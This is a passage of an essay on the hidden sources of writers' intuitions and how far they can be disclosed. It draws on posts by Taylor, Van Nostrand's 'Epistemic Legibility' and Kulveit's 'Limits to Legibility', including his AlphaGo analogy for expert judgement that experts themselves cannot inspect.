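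Charlie Steiner worked things out carefully for a more personal reason, "to protect me from myself". He would be happier to trust his gut for swing dancing or easy physics. In new research, or where something is working against human intuition, he thought it better to check, and he saw little point in reading authors who don't. Kekulé likewise warned, in a passage Hafner quotes, that unexamined dreams are like unripe fruit, which harms the people who eat it and "brings even the grower but little profit".

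### Intuitions that express a norm

The ideas discussed so far could be tested, at least in principle. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* separates intuitions that predict something, like the grandmaster's, from those that express how compelling a person finds a norm. An example of the second kind is the feeling that it would be arbitrary to give two outcomes different probabilities when one knows of no difference between them. The post argues that it makes no sense to ask for such an intuition's track record.

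Some statements could be either kind. Many people feel it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, even though they would pull a lever that sacrificed one person to save several. They may mean that their reluctance is a sign of a deeper moral difference between the cases, which they can't yet identify. That is a prediction, and evidence about where the reluctance came from could undermine it. Or they may simply find it compelling that one shouldn't push him, in which case the reliability of the feeling isn't the issue. Taylor has little sympathy for that second position. A commenter objected that many of the supposed norms are really facts about what words mean. Taylor disagreed, arguing that someone who understands the word "bad" but doesn't see why suffering is bad has made a mistake about values rather than language.

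Several of the practices Taylor listed, including virtue ethics and political radicalism, could produce both kinds of intuition. If a writer comes to suspect while meditating that a colleague is lying, readers can ask how often such impressions have been right. If the writer concludes instead that people ought to be gentler with each other, there may be nothing to test, and readers can only consider whether they find the idea compelling too. Taylor made a related point about philosophical scepticism, that asking "but you have the intuition too, don't you?" works only if the other person has the same intuition and admits it. When they don't have it, a writer may best help them see its appeal by describing the experience that led to it.

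## What writers could disclose

Describing such an experience is often harder than defending the idea. Near the end of the essay, Taylor wrote, "I don't have a solution to this problem at the moment," and explained that she preferred to discuss a problem before proposing solutions. She hoped that people could make sources easier to share, and so pass their ways of thinking on to each other much faster. She also offered two hints.

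Taylor writes that thinking about hidden sources made her appreciate forewords and prefaces more, because they often discuss "the messiness of idea-development", which the chapters leave out. Readers don't expect a preface to prove anything, so an author can mention the quarrel that started the book or two years spent on a wrong idea, and sceptical readers can skip to the first chapter.

For blog posts, Taylor suggested an extended bibliography that includes free-form text. She gave no example, but person B could have written, "I found this paper after I had finished most of the post. It agrees with my main point, and I have read only the first half." Readers who rely on peer review would still get their reference, and all readers would know that the idea didn't come from it. The note would take a minute to write, but B would have to admit to finding the paper late and reading only half of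 it, which a bare reference conceals.

### Essential and accidental difficulties

Taylor divided the obstacles to sharing a source into two groups. The essential difficulties come from teaching itself, because minds differ a lot and a teacher can't assume that a student already has the prerequisites for learning something. The accidental difficulties come from circumstances, and she listed social stigma, the limits of a style, embarrassment, politics and other people's privacy. An account of a meditation retreat might fail for an essential reason, because readers have never paid that sort of attention to their own minds, or for an accidental one, because the writer expects ridicule and never publishes it.

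A change of norms would help mainly with the accidental difficulties. Style is probably the easiest of these to fix. Taylor noted that writing that tries to convey an intuition may be personal or poetic and look out of place in academic writing, since it isn't trying to meet academic standards. A forum could accept such writing and label it. Embarrassment would presumably shrink as more people made similar admissions.

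Writers can have privacy reasons to hide a source even when readers are tolerant. If an idea came from watching a friend's marriage break down, the friend may object to the story being told. Reducing stigma would help in some cases, but readers are sometimes right to trust an idea less once they know its source, and a norm that stopped them would do harm.

Norms can help less with the essential difficulties, although Taylor did not regard these difficulties as fixed. In the comments she said that people can refine an intuition until it is more precise and "loadable to more different minds". Kekulé's diagrams did this for the benzene ring. But readers found Thurston's lecture notes difficult, even though he had no disreputable source to hide.

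### What the commenters proposed

Wentworth commented on Taylor's post that he had already been tracing the intuitions behind his theoretical work to their origins and writing up the most important ones. This was his main reason for reviewing the book *Design Principles of Biological Circuits*. He expected it to make his models much easier to pass on. The method works better when the source is a book, which readers can get for themselves, than when it is an altered state of mind.

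leggi thought a writer need only "leave some crumbs", and recalled phrases that people had used in the past, such as "I had an insight" or "It came to me when". The writer would finish the last phrase with an acceptable description, so that "I was in the desert" would be better than "off my face at event X". Hints like these tell readers that the idea didn't come entirely from the library, and they cost the writer almost nothing. But "I had an insight" could describe anything from a week of algebra to a drug trip. The desert may be true as well, and yet it leaves out what a reader would most want to know. leggi did add that it would be good if people had less need to hide parts of themselves.

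The most practical proposal was gjm's request for concrete examples, but none followed. An invented case gives some idea of how disclosure policies might compare. Suppose a writer has worked for several small companies and has come to distrust founders who talk a great deal about honesty. She could publish this claim with some psychology papers she found afterwards. Readers would then argue about the papers, but she would go on distrusting such founders whatever they concluded. She could add that the idea comes "from experience". Readers would then know there was more to it, but not how much. Or she could tell the whole story and let readers judge whether she had interpreted the events fairly. But her former colleagues would recognise themselves, and might have their own version of events.

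### Making claims easy to check

Two essays from 2022 address much the same question, although neither is a reply to Taylor. In *Epistemic Legibility*, Elizabeth Van Nostrand argued that being easy to argue with is a virtue separate from being correct. She routinely checked a few claims in a non-fiction book before trusting the rest, and noticed that this was far easier with some books than with others. She called the traits that made checking easier "epistemic legibility", borrowing "legible" from the political scientist James C. Scott.

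One of Van Nostrand's examples gives an exact figure for England's GDP in 1700, with the method and the tax records behind it. She produced the figure by hitting keys at random, but the claim is still very legible, because a reader who doubts it can check the method and records. "Historically, England was rich" is not legible, even if it's true. To dispute it, a reader has to imagine and answer every reason the writer might have had, and may well give up. Van Nostrand disliked that clear writers therefore get more criticism than vague ones.

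Van Nostrand accepted "gut feeling", repeated personal experience and the word of a trusted person as valid reasons for a belief, and added, "You just need to label them." So some of Taylor's sources would meet her standard if the writer admitted to them.

Van Nostrand also used to do something similar to what B did. When she wanted to mention a belief she had no citation for, she would search for it online and link to the first article that agreed with her. She came to regret this, partly because the article might be bad, and partly because its reasoning had never been hers, so if someone discredited it, she wouldn't necessarily change her mind or even feel obliged to look into it. She now thinks it more honest to say that she believes something and only vaguely remembers why.

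That second reason adds to Taylor's complaint, because citations found after the fact can also lead critics to spend effort on an argument the writer doesn't depend on. A commenter on *Epistemic Legibility* suggested that writers go further and say which of their reasons would most damage their case if it were false.

Van Nostrand acknowledged that legibility takes time and can make prose dry. It is risky among hostile people because it shows them which lies would work. It can also kill what she called butterfly ideas, which are too new to survive harsh criticism. Her rule is that a writer may declare an idea a butterfly and ask for gentle treatment, but this limits what the writer can ask people to do based on it. The same rule might suit an idea that came from a vision or a bout of cynicism.

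References don't always satisfy the people who ask for them, either. Another commenter quoted the blogger dynomight, whose readers kept complaining that a post on the dangers of humidifiers cited no papers, although it cited dozens. The complaints stopped after dynomight rewrote the post to begin more gently and concede more. Some readers who asked Hornbein for citations may likewise have been expressing a general doubt that more citations would not have removed.

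### Reasons invented on request

Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, offered "a gentle pushback" against Van Nostrand and others who had called for transparent reasoning. He worried about what people do when someone demands reasons they can't give.

Kulveit compared human experts to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and has roughly two parts. One searches through possible sequences of moves, which a person can follow as a series of board positions. The other is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is, based on an enormous number of past games. It is extremely hard to explain how any particular game affected the estimate. A person could therefore follow part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but not the most important part. Kulveit thought mastery of a subject often consists of similar well-trained judgement, which even the expert can't inspect.

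(A commenter objected that the full tree of possible moves is also far too large for anyone to read. The answer was that programmers can cut a tree down to a few readable lines of play, and can't do the same to a network.)

Programmers could also modify AlphaGo to find a few lines of play that happened to agree with the network's estimate. These might well convince an onlooker, but they would give only a superficial idea of why the program preferred the move. Kulveit believed that people often do something similar, with one mental process reaching the conclusion and another justifying it. He had sometimes noticed himself producing a plausible argument after making up his mind, and his conclusion hardly changed if someone refuted the argument. His evidence is introspective, but it matches what Van Nostrand reported about her links.

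Kulveit saw three risks in a strong norm of giving explicit reasons:

- It increases the pressure to invent arguments for conclusions that really rest on something else.
- It makes people worse at what they do. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player.
- It can lead people to give up a good judgement because someone has refuted the weak argument they invented for it.

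*The Seeker's Game*, a set of anonymous sketches based on interviews and conversations in Berkeley in 2023, describes a likely case of the first risk. A man called Adrian in the text develops his ideas through free association, parables and stream-of-consciousness writing. Before he posts anything on LessWrong, he restructures it and adds "citations, rationalisations and legible arguments", because he thinks people might otherwise dismiss it. This closely resembles the practice Taylor described, although the piece doesn't mention her. It is only one man's account, condensed from notes by an interviewer who did not know how typical such experiences were.

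One person who discussed Adrian's case called the practice lying and said that it destroys the evidence of how someone reached an idea. Another answered that explaining an idea and explaining how you reached it are separate jobs, both worth doing, and suggested keeping the rough account in a separate document linked from the finished one. That would be even simpler than Taylor's bibliography for a writer like Adrian, who already has the draft.

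### Three versions of a conversation

Kulveit illustrated his own remedy with three versions of a short conversation. Someone asks a friend why it would be a bad idea to get a certain man to use "Getting Things Done", a system for organising tasks. In the first version, the friend doesn't know exactly and just feels that it won't help the man.

In the second version, the friend cites two Twitter threads, one about failed replications of research on similar techniques and one about over-organised people being less creative. The questioner points out that the studies are weak, and the friend gives in. This is worse than the first version, though it sounds more open. The threads were probably never the friend's real reason, and the two of them have discarded a judgement that may have been better than the studies.

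In the third version, the friend admits to being unable to explain the judgement transparently. The friend has a sense that the system carries a fairly high risk of poor results for this man, which probably comes from meeting a hundred people on various courses who were trying to do some good in the world. Similar feelings had been right more than half the time.

The questioner now has far more information than in the first version, and can ask how closely the hundred people resembled this man, or what happened when the feeling was wrong. The friend doesn't have to describe those people, which would take days, betray confidences, and probably still not give the questioner the same judgement. In Taylor's terms, the friend avoids the privacy problem and doesn't have to solve the problem of teaching. The writer who distrusts founders could do the same by reporting that she had felt this way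 about six of them and that four later punished someone for speaking frankly.

A track record like this needs a baseline. If 70% of people who try a new system give it up, someone who predicts failure every time will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the people. Being right "more than half" the time could then be worse than always predicting failure. A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* thought the friend should also make specific predictions, such as that the system would make the man more anxious, or that it would work for two weeks and then stop.

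### Records that nobody can check

Another commenter on *Limits to Legibility* feared people who answer criticism of their reasoning by claiming intuition and a good record, then answer criticism of their record by insisting that critics engage with the argument. The commenter ofer, replying to Kulveit, thought that pressing people for reasons is probably useful when the stakes are high and an unconscious desire for status or power may be affecting their judgement. Even if the reasons are invented, onlookers can examine them.

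Kulveit applied his view to disagreements about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He thought that the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky often differed in "taste", and that a newcomer was like a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree. A commenter objected that grandmasters have won and lost many games, which trains their judgement and lets other people check it, while intuitions about AI safety have had no such test. The reply was that people can look at someone's past research and at whether they were among the first to make good arguments. This is some evidence of ability, but weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions. The same difficulty affects political radicalism and mystical philosophy, where a writer may wait decades to find out whether a hunch was right, or never find out.

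People can sometimes learn from an unexplained judgement when feedback is quick. One commenter, who enjoys chess puzzles, described playing a rejected move against a chess program to see why the move loses. The program's replies show that the move is bad but not why, so the player has to work out the missing idea. A writer on politics can't offer readers this kind of feedback.

Kulveit thought that society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and that some people should specialise in it while others concentrated on being good at their subject. Over time he became more convinced that such transparency has limits, and in a later note on *Limits to Legibility* he ranked understanding those limits among perhaps the five most important things for an aspiring rationalist.

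The commenter who feared excuses about track records also thought that the right amount of explanation depends on the audience. When writing for strangers, the commenter relied heavily on legible arguments and a track record. With close friends, the commenter spent a lot of time saying "completely unjustifiable things" that pointed at something important, and together they worked out what it was, sometimes over months.
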